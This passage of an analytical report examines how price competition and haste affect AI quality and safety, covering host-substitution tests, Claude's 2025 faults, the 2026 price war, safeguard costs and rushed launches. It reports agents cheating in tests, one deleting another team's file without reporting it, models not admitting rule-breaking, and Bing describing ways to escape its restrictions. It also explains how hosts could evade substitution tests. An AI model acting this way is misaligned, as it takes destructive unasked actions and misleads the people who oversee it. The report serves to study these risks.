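Suppose two answers from the host share 60% of their characters on average, and so do two answers from the reference copy. If an answer from the host and one from the reference copy also share 60% on average, D is zero. If they share 55%, D is 0.60 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.10. The shuffling shows how often a D that large would occur by chance.

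Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered in various ways. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they then applied it to 31 endpoints, each a host's copy of one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's files. If all 31 had been faithful copies, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged one or two.

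The test is also cheap, since 25 prompts with ten answers from each side take only 500 short requests. In the earlier reputation example, if a customer ran such a test every week and left after a failure, the honest price for a short-lived business would fall from $16.88 to about $10.18.

But a difference detected by the test may not be a decline in quality. A host can fail by compressing the model, but also by adding a safety instruction or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as written by AI). The 11 mismatches therefore don't mean that 11 hosts were cheating their customers.

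Outsiders can't run a reference copy of a closed model because they don't have its files. A customer can compare answers saved in March with answers from June and may find that something changed, but this won't show whether the March version was what the developer had advertised. Short test prompts also provide little evidence of whether an agent will still be working properly two hours into a job.

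A dishonest host can make detection much harder by substituting a smaller model only some of the time. If it diverts a random 10% of requests, the tester needs about 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution as if it diverted them all, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the share diverted. The host also saves only a tenth as much, so testing limits what it can gain. A host that recognises the test prompts can save more by sending those to the real model and everything else to the smaller one.

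In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found that tests relying only on a model's text output were weak against subtle changes, such as mild compression, and against hosts that adapted to the test. Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, gave stronger evidence, but many providers don't release them.

Cai and colleagues also discussed secure hardware that could certify which model a host is running. This would work even if the host recognised test prompts, but the host has to agree to install the hardware. An honest host could use the certificates to attract customers, who might then start to distrust hosts without them.

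### Three faults in Claude

The best-known case of silent degradation involved a developer's own service. In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse or less consistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this at first looked like normal variation, but Anthropic eventually traced it to three separate faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* described what they did:

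- The system sent some requests to the wrong servers.
- Some answers contained odd characters or broken code.
- The system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

The decline ran from early August to early September, and Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had countermeasures in place for all three problems by 12 September. It closed the case on 17 September, about six weeks after the decline began.

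Users probably noticed first because the faults came and went. Suppose a fault affects 2% of requests and lowers the success rate on those from 90% to 60%. The overall success rate would fall only to 89.4%. A developer would need about 40,000 test questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. But a programmer who gets broken code notices at once, and many programmers complaining in the same week give the developer a reason to investigate. Complaints are unreliable evidence, though, because people also complain when a model hasn't changed and they have merely given it harder work.

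Nothing in these descriptions suggests that Anthropic was trying to save money. A cost-cutting measure would be more likely to affect everyone on a plan, or everyone at busy hours, and it would make them cheaper to serve, whereas putting stray characters into answers saves no money. Still, InfoQ reported that people in the industry pointed to the difficulty of running Claude on three hardware platforms. Using several kinds of chips lets a provider buy capacity wherever it is available, but each kind adds another place where the model can go wrong. The pressure to serve more customers may therefore have made the accident more likely, even if nobody decided to lower quality.

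The case is some evidence that the market can protect quality. Customers noticed the faults, and Anthropic investigated, published an explanation and said it would change its processes. The case is also evidence that detection is slow, since six weeks is more than a third of the 16-week lead in the earlier examples. These faults sometimes produced visible nonsense, so a model that only made slightly more mistakes could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

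### What outside tests add

Customers who can't run thousands of tests could rely on someone who does. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. Despite their similar index scores, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

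The tasks were unusually close to the work a business buys. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the October round, explains that the models had to gather context and use tools for jobs such as graphic design and planning a research project. This realism kept the sample small. The October round had 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 17 points. The November gap is large enough to matter to a buyer but may be partly due to luck.

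An index can also put two models in the wrong order for a particular customer. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. Engineering teams account for most of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so the overall ranking would have misled many of the largest buyers.

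Even realistic tests rank models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. This ranking and Epoch's could each be right for different work, so buyers need to find a test that resembles the work they want done.

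These comparisons help a customer choose a model, but a tester would have to run the same tests on the same model every few weeks to detect a cut in quality. Epoch's method is poorly suited to that because people have to grade each result.

### Agents that cheat

Buyers can also miss misconduct when an agent finishes the job. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat, which covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A customer who checked only for more free space would have been satisfied.

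In Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, lists three other OpenAI models next, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. The results independently support OpenAI's claim that it made its agents better at respecting limits after the Hugging Face break-in, although the test also covers other kinds of cheating.

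Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list price. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Fable's price as considerably lower than its predecessor's.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million tokens, input and output | $8 and $40 | $8 and $40 |
| Average score on Epoch's work tasks (Hong) | 82% | 65% |
| Runs in which the agent cheated (Gray Swan) | 4.1% | 0.8% |

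The two models have the same price but are reliable in different ways, so a customer choosing between them has to weigh better work on Epoch's tasks against less cheating on Gray Swan's. Two models are too few to establish whether customers who pay more generally get more honest agents.

Gray Swan's other results don't settle whether models cheat more because they are cheaper. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, and open-weight models usually cost less. But their developers also train them differently, so the low price may not be the reason. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Grok 4.7, a closed model from SpaceXAI, cheated in 50.9%. A fairer test of price would compare models that one developer released at the same time and sold at different prices.

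The differences at the top of the ranking are also less certain than those further down. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. With exactly 125 runs, 0.8% would be a single case of cheating, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4.4%. A model with five cases could have a true rate between 1.3% and 9.1%. Those ranges overlap, so Astra's lead over Fable could be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Grok is too large for that. Scenarios written to catch cheating presumably also offer more opportunities to cheat than an average job does.

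An earlier government test put the two companies in a different order. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models broke the rules in hacking tests without being prompted to cheat. It used another AI model to review their reasoning and actions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gave rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. When asked afterwards, most of the models did not acknowledge any wrongdoing.

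AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some cheating. A business customer that sees only the finished work will probably miss more than a specialised monitor with access to the model's reasoning.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. It says it tests each new release and publishes every result. If customers start to use these cheating rates to choose a model, providers will tend to lose sales when their models cheat more, as they do when uptime gets worse. The tracker is too new to show whether customers will do this. A rate measured at launch also won't reflect later changes in how the provider runs the model.

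### Routers and checks on hosts

A routing service handles requests from many customers, so it can spot faults that individual customers would miss. Li and colleagues found that 77.1% of default routing configurations on AI Ping prioritized performance. For the model DeepSeek-V3.2, routed requests produced text about 90% faster on average than requests sent directly to the official service. For Qwen3-32B, routing 1.5 million requests cost 4,577 yuan, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at official prices.

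These results show that a host can gain business by being faster or cheaper, but they don't show that better answers win business, because the router didn't measure answer quality. Routing by speed could even reward hidden cuts, since a host that compresses its copy of a model may become faster and so attract more requests. If it also uses some of the savings to cut its price by 30%, OpenRouter's default rule doubles its weight.

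Routers can reduce this problem by also measuring some aspects of output quality, as OpenRouter does when it tracks how dependably a model operates other software. A program can check whether a model's instruction to another program has the right format, so this kind of quality is easy to monitor across millions of requests. Checking whether a summary of a contract is accurate takes much more work.

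Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check hosts, since users may blame them for a host's bad answers. In 2025 Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, published a tool that tests how well hosts' copies of Kimi K2 call other software, using Moonshot's own service as the benchmark. A developer is well placed to run such tests because it has the original files and knows how the model should behave. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades. Customers would have more reason to trust the results if someone else could repeat them.

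Large customers, such as banks, can also afford to test a service themselves every week, which would be too expensive for a florist. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 88%, a business needs about 3,800 tasks with known answers in each round of testing. If each task costs 20.8 cents, as the example request does on Fable 5.2, a round costs about $790.

Li and colleagues found that older models such as Qwen2.5-72B kept receiving requests after newer ones came out, and suggest this is because customers stay with versions they have already tested in their own applications. Staying with a tested version protects customers from surprises in a new model, but not from a host that changes how it runs the old one.

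## What pays for falling prices?

A seller that cuts its price may have found a cheaper way to run the model, accepted a smaller profit, or stopped doing something customers can't see, such as filtering requests or testing for an extra month. AI prices fell far enough in the second half of 2026 to justify checking how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

### A long fall, but not at the top

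In June 2020, OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. By February 2025, Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, for $0.10. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents this 600-fold fall, which is equivalent to a price cut of about three-quarters every year.

Du also estimated separate trends for three price bands. Prices halved every 1.10 years among models that cost less than $0.50 and every 1.55 years in the middle band, but followed almost no trend among models above $5. Part of this result comes from the banding, since a model whose price falls to $4 drops out of the top band. But list prices for top models also show little steady decline. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4o cost $5 in May 2024, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 in 2026.

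The price of a given level of ability fell steadily. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts the cost per task of the company's small Luna model at roughly 6% of what comparable models cost a year earlier, when those models were among the best on sale.

OpenAI's main model became more expensive in the year before the price war. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in August 2025. GPT-5.5 launched in spring 2026 at $5 and $30, twice the rates of GPT-5.4. Many customers felt they were getting too little for their money. Axios reported in June that 40% of the nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consultancy Bain said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

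### The price war of 2026

The price cuts began on 30 July, three weeks after GPT-5.6 went on sale. The table draws on Willison's price log and a timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

| Date | Model | Input and output, per million tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 and $1.20 | Down 80% |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 and $12 | Down 20% |
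| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 and $10 | Temporary launch price becomes permanent |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 and $20 | Down 20% on input and 33% on output, for three months |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | Cached tokens down 75%, to $0.25 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | Down 20% from Opus 5; cached tokens down 60%, to $0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | Half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
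| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | Down 50% on input and 58% on output |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 and $0.50 | Down 90% from Haiku 4.5 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 and $5 | Down 50% on input and 58% on output |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | Down 20% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | Down 20%; cached tokens down 60%, to $0.40 |

How much a customer's bill fell depends on the model. The programming agent's request in the earlier example has 10,000 new input tokens, 40,000 cached tokens and 3,000 output tokens. Between June and late September, its cost fell by 91% with OpenAI's small model, from 3.2 cents to 0.29 cents; by 66% with OpenAI's main model, Sol, from 16 cents to 5.4 cents; and by only 28% with Anthropic's best model, from 29 cents to 20.8 cents. The same request would have cost about 4.8 cents with GPT-5 in August 2025,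 so the price war mostly reversed a year of increases for OpenAI's main model, though customers now get a much better model.

Cuts to the price of cached tokens matter most for agents, because they reread so much text. Woolf assumes that cached tokens account for nearly all of the cost of programming with Fable, and so estimates that the cut on 1 September made it 70–75% cheaper. That estimate seems too high. The cost of a request with 200,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new ones and 1,000 output tokens would have fallen by 56%, from 27 cents to 12.

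The companies were clearly watching each other. On 21 September, Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.7 and promoted it on value for money. Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models the next day, within hours of each other. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported that these releases removed much of Grok's price advantage within 24 hours. Google instead launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $2 and $10 and announced that both prices would double on 1 December.

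### How much cheaper serving explains

OpenAI attributed the July cuts to more efficient software. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, quotes its engineers' account. Chips can sit idle while they wait for data from memory, even if each calculation is fast. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for calculations the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. Sol then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chips. OpenAI said this work helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that Sol's other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient.

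If these two savings are separate, the cost of a token falls by about 30%, since 0.80/1.15 is 0.70. Whether that can pay for an 80% price cut depends on how profitable the model was before. Let m be the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to run the model for customers. If the price falls by a share p and the serving cost by a share s, the new margin is:

1 − (1 − m)(1 − s)/(1 − p)

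If OpenAI's published savings (s = 30%) were its only ones, it could cut Luna's price by four-fifths (p = 80%) and still sell above cost only if its earlier margin, m, was at least 71%. A margin that high is possible. Luna's original input price matched that of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, so OpenAI may have based it on what rivals charged.

Engineering alone also has trouble explaining the pattern of the July cuts. Better software should make all three GPT-5.6 models cheaper to run by broadly similar amounts, but OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. Only Terra's cut is close to the published savings. Luna had the cheapest competitors, and Woolf points out that, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, it would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut. OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements and may have saved more on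 Luna than on the larger models, but it did not publish each model's costs.

Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that both companies gave similar reasons for the September cuts. OpenAI credited "improvements in caching and inference", inference being the work of running a trained model. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less computing power to serve than Opus 5 and that it was passing on the savings through lower prices and higher usage limits. Anthropic's explanation is fairly convincing because the company was short of computing power at the time. A company in that position would normally avoid attracting more use unless each request needed less computing power.

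Anthropic estimated that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less to run than Opus 5, but it didn't say how much less the model costs to serve. PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's overall gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. If Opus earned that margin, a 40% price cut would have reduced it to 7% with no change in serving costs, or to 25% if serving costs fell by 20%. Serving costs would have had to fall by 40% to keep the margin at 44%.

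Over the longer period, Du attributes essentially all of the cost decline to better software and model design, and almost none to better chips. But the software and design share is a residual, the part of the decline left after accounting for the factors Du measured. Du's data include list prices and training costs but not what companies spent serving customers, so the residual could also include smaller profits or less testing.

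### Thinner margins and other people's money

Some price decisions look more like responses to competitors than to costs. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 after its launch period, but it made the launch price permanent eleven days after OpenAI's July cuts. Anthropic probably already knew what the model cost to serve when it planned the increase, so competition is the simpler explanation.

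Anthropic's filing for its share sale is the best public evidence of how lower prices affected profits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, but the adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% to 15%.

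If Anthropic had earned that $600 million with the same costs, its margin would have been about 18%, so lower prices could explain around three of the four points. But the company mainly blamed expensive computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, which says Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If these contracts were mostly new that quarter, a 16% premium would be enough to explain the whole fall in the margin. The two causes could then add up to more than the actual fall, which would mean Anthropic saved money elsewhere, perhaps by serving each token more cheaply.

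These accounts also end on 30 September, just over a week after Opus 5.5 came out and before Anthropic cut Haiku's prices and Fable's input and output prices. Most of the effect of its price cuts will appear in later accounts.

There is less evidence about OpenAI, whose June filing for a share sale was confidential. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of a private presentation that projected a cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. The deficit also covers other spending, such as research and new capacity, so it doesn't show that OpenAI sells tokens below cost. But it does mean that investors expect to pay a large part of the company's costs for years, and some of that money may be supporting low prices.

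Anthropic has enough outside money that it doesn't have to cut safety work to pay for a price cut. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A $100 million testing programme would use less than 0.1% of that. The price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) implies that the share sale would raise another $56–63 billion before fees.

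That could change if sales slow. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, but its customers can leave at any time. Peterson cites a Reuters report on an earlier total of at least $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic would owe even if it didn't use the capacity. If 80% of a company's costs are fixed in this way, it must cut its other spending by a quarter to save 5% of the total. Testers' salaries and research budgets are easier to cut than a signed contract for chips. Kahn adds that slower demand would put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins.

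A provider that earns less on each token may still have just as much money for safety if it sells many more tokens. Mills reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities found total spending on AI rising as the price per token fell.

### What would reveal a cut in safety work

Companies publish little about their safety spending, and American accounting rules don't require them to report it separately. Model testers' salaries would normally count as research and development, and filters that run on requests would normally count as part of the cost of serving customers. Either total can rise even if the company does less of the safety work it covers.

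Even an exact figure for safety spending could mislead, because AI is making some of the work cheaper. Anthropic says in its S-1 filing that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company could therefore spend less and run more tests. But it also warns that misaligned models could undermine this research, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because they have become better at hiding their objectives.

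Better evidence would include how much computing power and staff time each model's safety tests took, how many days testers had with the final version, and what share of customers' requests passed through filters. Outside evaluators could check these figures without publishing the tests. If a company lowered its prices from one model to the next while also shortening tests or using fewer filters, that would suggest that savings on safety work funded part of the price cut.

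The companies' statements suggest that they did not cut safety work to lower prices. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had gone through the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. It also gave the model the level of cybersecurity, biology and AI development safeguards previously reserved for Fable 5.1. OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards against hacking when it cut the price of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But neither company said what the safeguards cost, and both models are fairly expensive. The deepest price cuts were on Luna and Haiku, where safeguards could take up a much larger share of the price.

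Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh the interests of people its conduct affects against those of its shareholders. This gives its directors a legal basis for spending money on safety work that customers don't ask for, but doesn't set a minimum for that spending.

### What safeguards cost per request

In January 2025, Anthropic described its first Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that check prompts and answers against written rules. They are mainly meant to stop people from getting help with weapons through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

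A year later, Anthropic published a version that added only about 1% to the computing power and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A very cheap test, which partly relies on the calculations the main model has already done, looks at every exchange. Only suspicious ones go to a larger classifier. If the first test adds 0.5% to the cost of a request and sends 2% of requests to a second test that adds 25%, the average cost is:

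0.5% + 2% × 25% = 1%

The filter's overhead fell by a factor of about 24, while OpenAI's largest single price cut of 2026 was fivefold, so filters of this kind now account for a smaller share of the price. A stricter filter would cost more because it would send more requests to the second test.

Monitoring agents can be more expensive because the monitor has to read what the agent reads and writes. If a provider checks each step of the example request using a model with GPT-6 Luna's list prices, and the older text is cached, the check costs about 0.17 cents. That adds 0.8% to the cost of the request if the agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2, but about 60% if it runs on Luna. The provider's own costs are lower than its list prices, but the proportions should be similar. A provider can easily afford to monitor its most capable agents this way, but has a strong reason to check only a sample of its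 cheapest agents' steps. That may be acceptable if the cheap agents can do less damage, but they may also run in much larger numbers.

### How an 80% price cut changes the balance

A developer pays for pre-release testing and safety training only once per model, so a price cut affects those costs differently from the cost of filters and monitoring.

Suppose a developer charges $1 per million tokens for a model, and customers use 500 trillion tokens over the model's life. Serving the model costs 20 cents per million tokens, and an older kind of filter adds 3 cents. The developer spent $20 million on testing and safety training. It then cuts the price by 80%, to 20 cents, and better software reduces the serving cost by 30%, to 14 cents.

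| | Before the cut | After, same use | After, five times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500m | $100m | $500m |
| Serving | $100m | $70m | $350m |
| Filter | $15m | $15m | $75m |
| Testing and safety training | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Left for everything else | $365m | −$5m | $55m |

The cost of the filter rises from 3% of revenue to 15%, however much use grows. The cost of testing and training rises from 4% to 20% if use stays the same, but returns to 4% if use grows fivefold. A price war that attracts many new customers therefore puts much more pressure on safeguards the developer pays for on every request than on work it does once.

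The incentive to remove the filter grows even faster than the filter's cost as a share of revenue. Before the price cut, removing it would have increased the money left over by 4%. After the cut, with five times the use, removing it would more than double the money left over, from $55 million to $130 million. But if the filter cost only 1% of serving, like Anthropic's newer one, it would cost $3.5 million, and the developer would gain less than 3% by removing it. Cheaper safeguards may therefore protect safety in a price war more than a company's good intentions do.

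Price cuts can also make delaying a release less costly. If the model in the example sells for 50 weeks, it earns $7.7 million a week at the old price, after serving and filter costs, and $1.5 million a week at the new price, even with five times the use. A developer of cheap models therefore loses less profit by testing for another week, although it may still worry about losing customers to a rival that launches first.

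Some safeguards cost a company more in lost sales than in computing. Storing customers' data for 30 days is cheap, but some businesses won't allow it. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with customers' dislike of several Opus models. If data retention reduced that quarter's revenue by 1%, Anthropic would have lost about $170 million. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to weaken this kind of safeguard.

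### When capacity runs short

Providers can also save money by keeping fewer spare chips for busy periods. Customers notice this as outages, slow answers and tighter usage limits.

Thin margins make spare capacity less attractive. Suppose a provider has to pay in advance for computing power, at 56 cents for every dollar of sales it can support, which gives a gross margin of 44%. Capacity for one more dollar of sales earns 44 cents if customers need it and loses 56 cents if they don't, so it is worth buying only if the chance that they will need it is above 56%. A provider that considered nothing else would have enough capacity to meet all demand only 44% of the time. If price cuts reduced its margin to 20%, it would have enough only 20% of the time.

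No serious provider plans that way, because customers it turns away may not come back. If each dollar of unmet demand also costs the provider $5 of later profit, it should have enough capacity 91% of the time at the higher margin and 87% at the lower one. The fear of losing customers therefore protects uptime much more than the margin does, as reputation theory would predict for quality that customers notice immediately.

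Anthropic's reliability record in 2026 looks more like the result of a shortage of computing power than of an attempt to save money. Its API was down for nearly 12 hours over the summer, yet between July and September it spent $5.0 billion, nearly 30% of its revenue for the quarter, on short-term computing power. Anthropic may have ordered too little long-term capacity earlier, when it would have been cheaper, but very few people expected its sales to grow twelvefold in a year. Software faults also cause outages that extra chips wouldn't prevent, so the total downtime doesn't show how much the shortage contributed.

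More efficient models can relieve a shortage of chips. If each request needs 20% less computing power, the same chips can handle 25% more requests, which helps explain how Anthropic could raise its usage limits and cut prices at the same time in September. But a price cut attracts more use. If use doubles after a 20% efficiency gain, the provider needs 60% more chips than before. A provider that matches a rival's price cut without the efficiency or capacity to support it could therefore become less reliable, even though it never decided to lower quality.

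Models that reason in fewer words are also cheaper to run, but they leave less written reasoning for a monitor to check. If competition favours such designs, models could become harder to oversee even if providers spend as much on safety as before.

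## Rushed releases, what went wrong and what it cost

Time pressure leaves a clearer public record than price pressure, because launches have dates and their failures often make the news. Haste caused a failure only if the deadline cut out work that would have found or fixed the fault, so a model failing soon after a rival's launch doesn't prove that haste was to blame. Some well-known failures meet that standard, but in others the company already had the warning it needed or had trained the model towards the wrong goal.

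### Bard and Bing, February 2023

ChatGPT's success after November 2022 threatened Google's search business and gave Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, a chance to compete with it. Google introduced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot.

Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake. Asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope might interest a nine-year-old, Bard said, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. A telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error just before Google presented more of its AI work in Paris, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value that day. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter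 and Bensinger cite an analyst who said Google had been scrambling to catch up and had rushed the announcement.

Haste is a good explanation for the mistake in Google's advertisement for Bard, since checking the claim would have taken only a few minutes. It does little to explain why the model made things up, because all chatbots did so at the time and another month of testing wouldn't have fixed it. A Google spokesperson told Bove, for *A robot’s $100 billion error* (2023), that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing and that the company was starting a programme for outside testers that week. Google had therefore advertised Bard, which the public couldn't use yet, before most of that testing took place.

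The fall in Alphabet's shares is weaker evidence that investors punish haste. Google gave no details in its presentation of how or when Bard would become part of its main search engine, while Microsoft had just announced that its version was already out. Coulter and Bensinger attribute the fall partly to worries that Google was losing ground, and investors who sold for that reason were punishing Google for being slow.

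Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They subtract the change they would have expected from the market's movement that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose the market fell by 1% that Wednesday and Alphabet had an α of zero and a β of 1.1. Then 6.9 percentage points of its 8% fall would be abnormal, or about $93 billion of the company's previous $1.35 trillion value. But the formula removes only the market's movement. It can't separate the effects of the wrong answer, the disappointing presentation and Microsoft's launch, because all three happened within about a day. Separating them would be hard even with minute-by-minute prices, since the presentation followed so soon after the Reuters report.

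Microsoft's Bing chatbot argued with early users, described ways to escape its restrictions, and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had warned Microsoft about rushing it into Bing without further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises.

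Microsoft's review, *The new Bing &amp; Edge*, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or let users provoke it. The company also said people were using the chatbot for entertainment, which it "didn't fully envision". About two weeks after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*.

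Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later defended the launch in an interview with Wired, according to an account carried by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. He said that once Microsoft had the model, it had to build a "safety harness" before launching the chatbot, and suggested that a lab couldn't reproduce some of the prompts real users would send. Lab tests do miss many faults for that reason, but they probably didn't have to miss this one, because a tester can ask a chatbot 15 questions in less than an hour.

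Microsoft may also have had the evidence already. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have seen the same behaviour months before the columnist did. In that case, a longer test would have helped only if someone with the authority to delay the launch had read the complaints. OpenAI's warning also suggests that Microsoft knew enough to wait, but the chance to take search customers from Google gave it a reason to launch.

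The launch did Microsoft little harm that outsiders can measure. Its shares rose about 3% on the day Alphabet's fell, although the worst conversations weren't yet public. The main harm was a less useful product, since a chatbot that stops after five turns can't do much of what people wanted from it.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handled speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. It was the first major model to go through OpenAI's new preparedness framework, a set of checks for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the Sun Journal, cites three people familiar with the matter who said some members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry the checks to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. The company sent out invitations to a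 launch party before testing began, and the testers did their evaluations in a single week.

A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the team had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team member said a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team had agreed not to work that way again. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

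The week of tests followed several weeks of rehearsal, so the work took more than a week in all. The fallback plan also meant that OpenAI could have kept its launch date even if the results had been bad. The short schedule probably did the most harm to the review of the results. The team warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and recommends changes, that it would have little time to do so.

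The process was rushed, but there is no public sign that GPT-4o had a catastrophic ability that a longer test would have revealed. Employees had expected the model to pass, which fits Choi and colleagues' prediction that firms in a hurry mostly cut checks they think their product will pass. A company could also get used to short tests this way, because each model that turns out to be safe makes the next short test look more reasonable.

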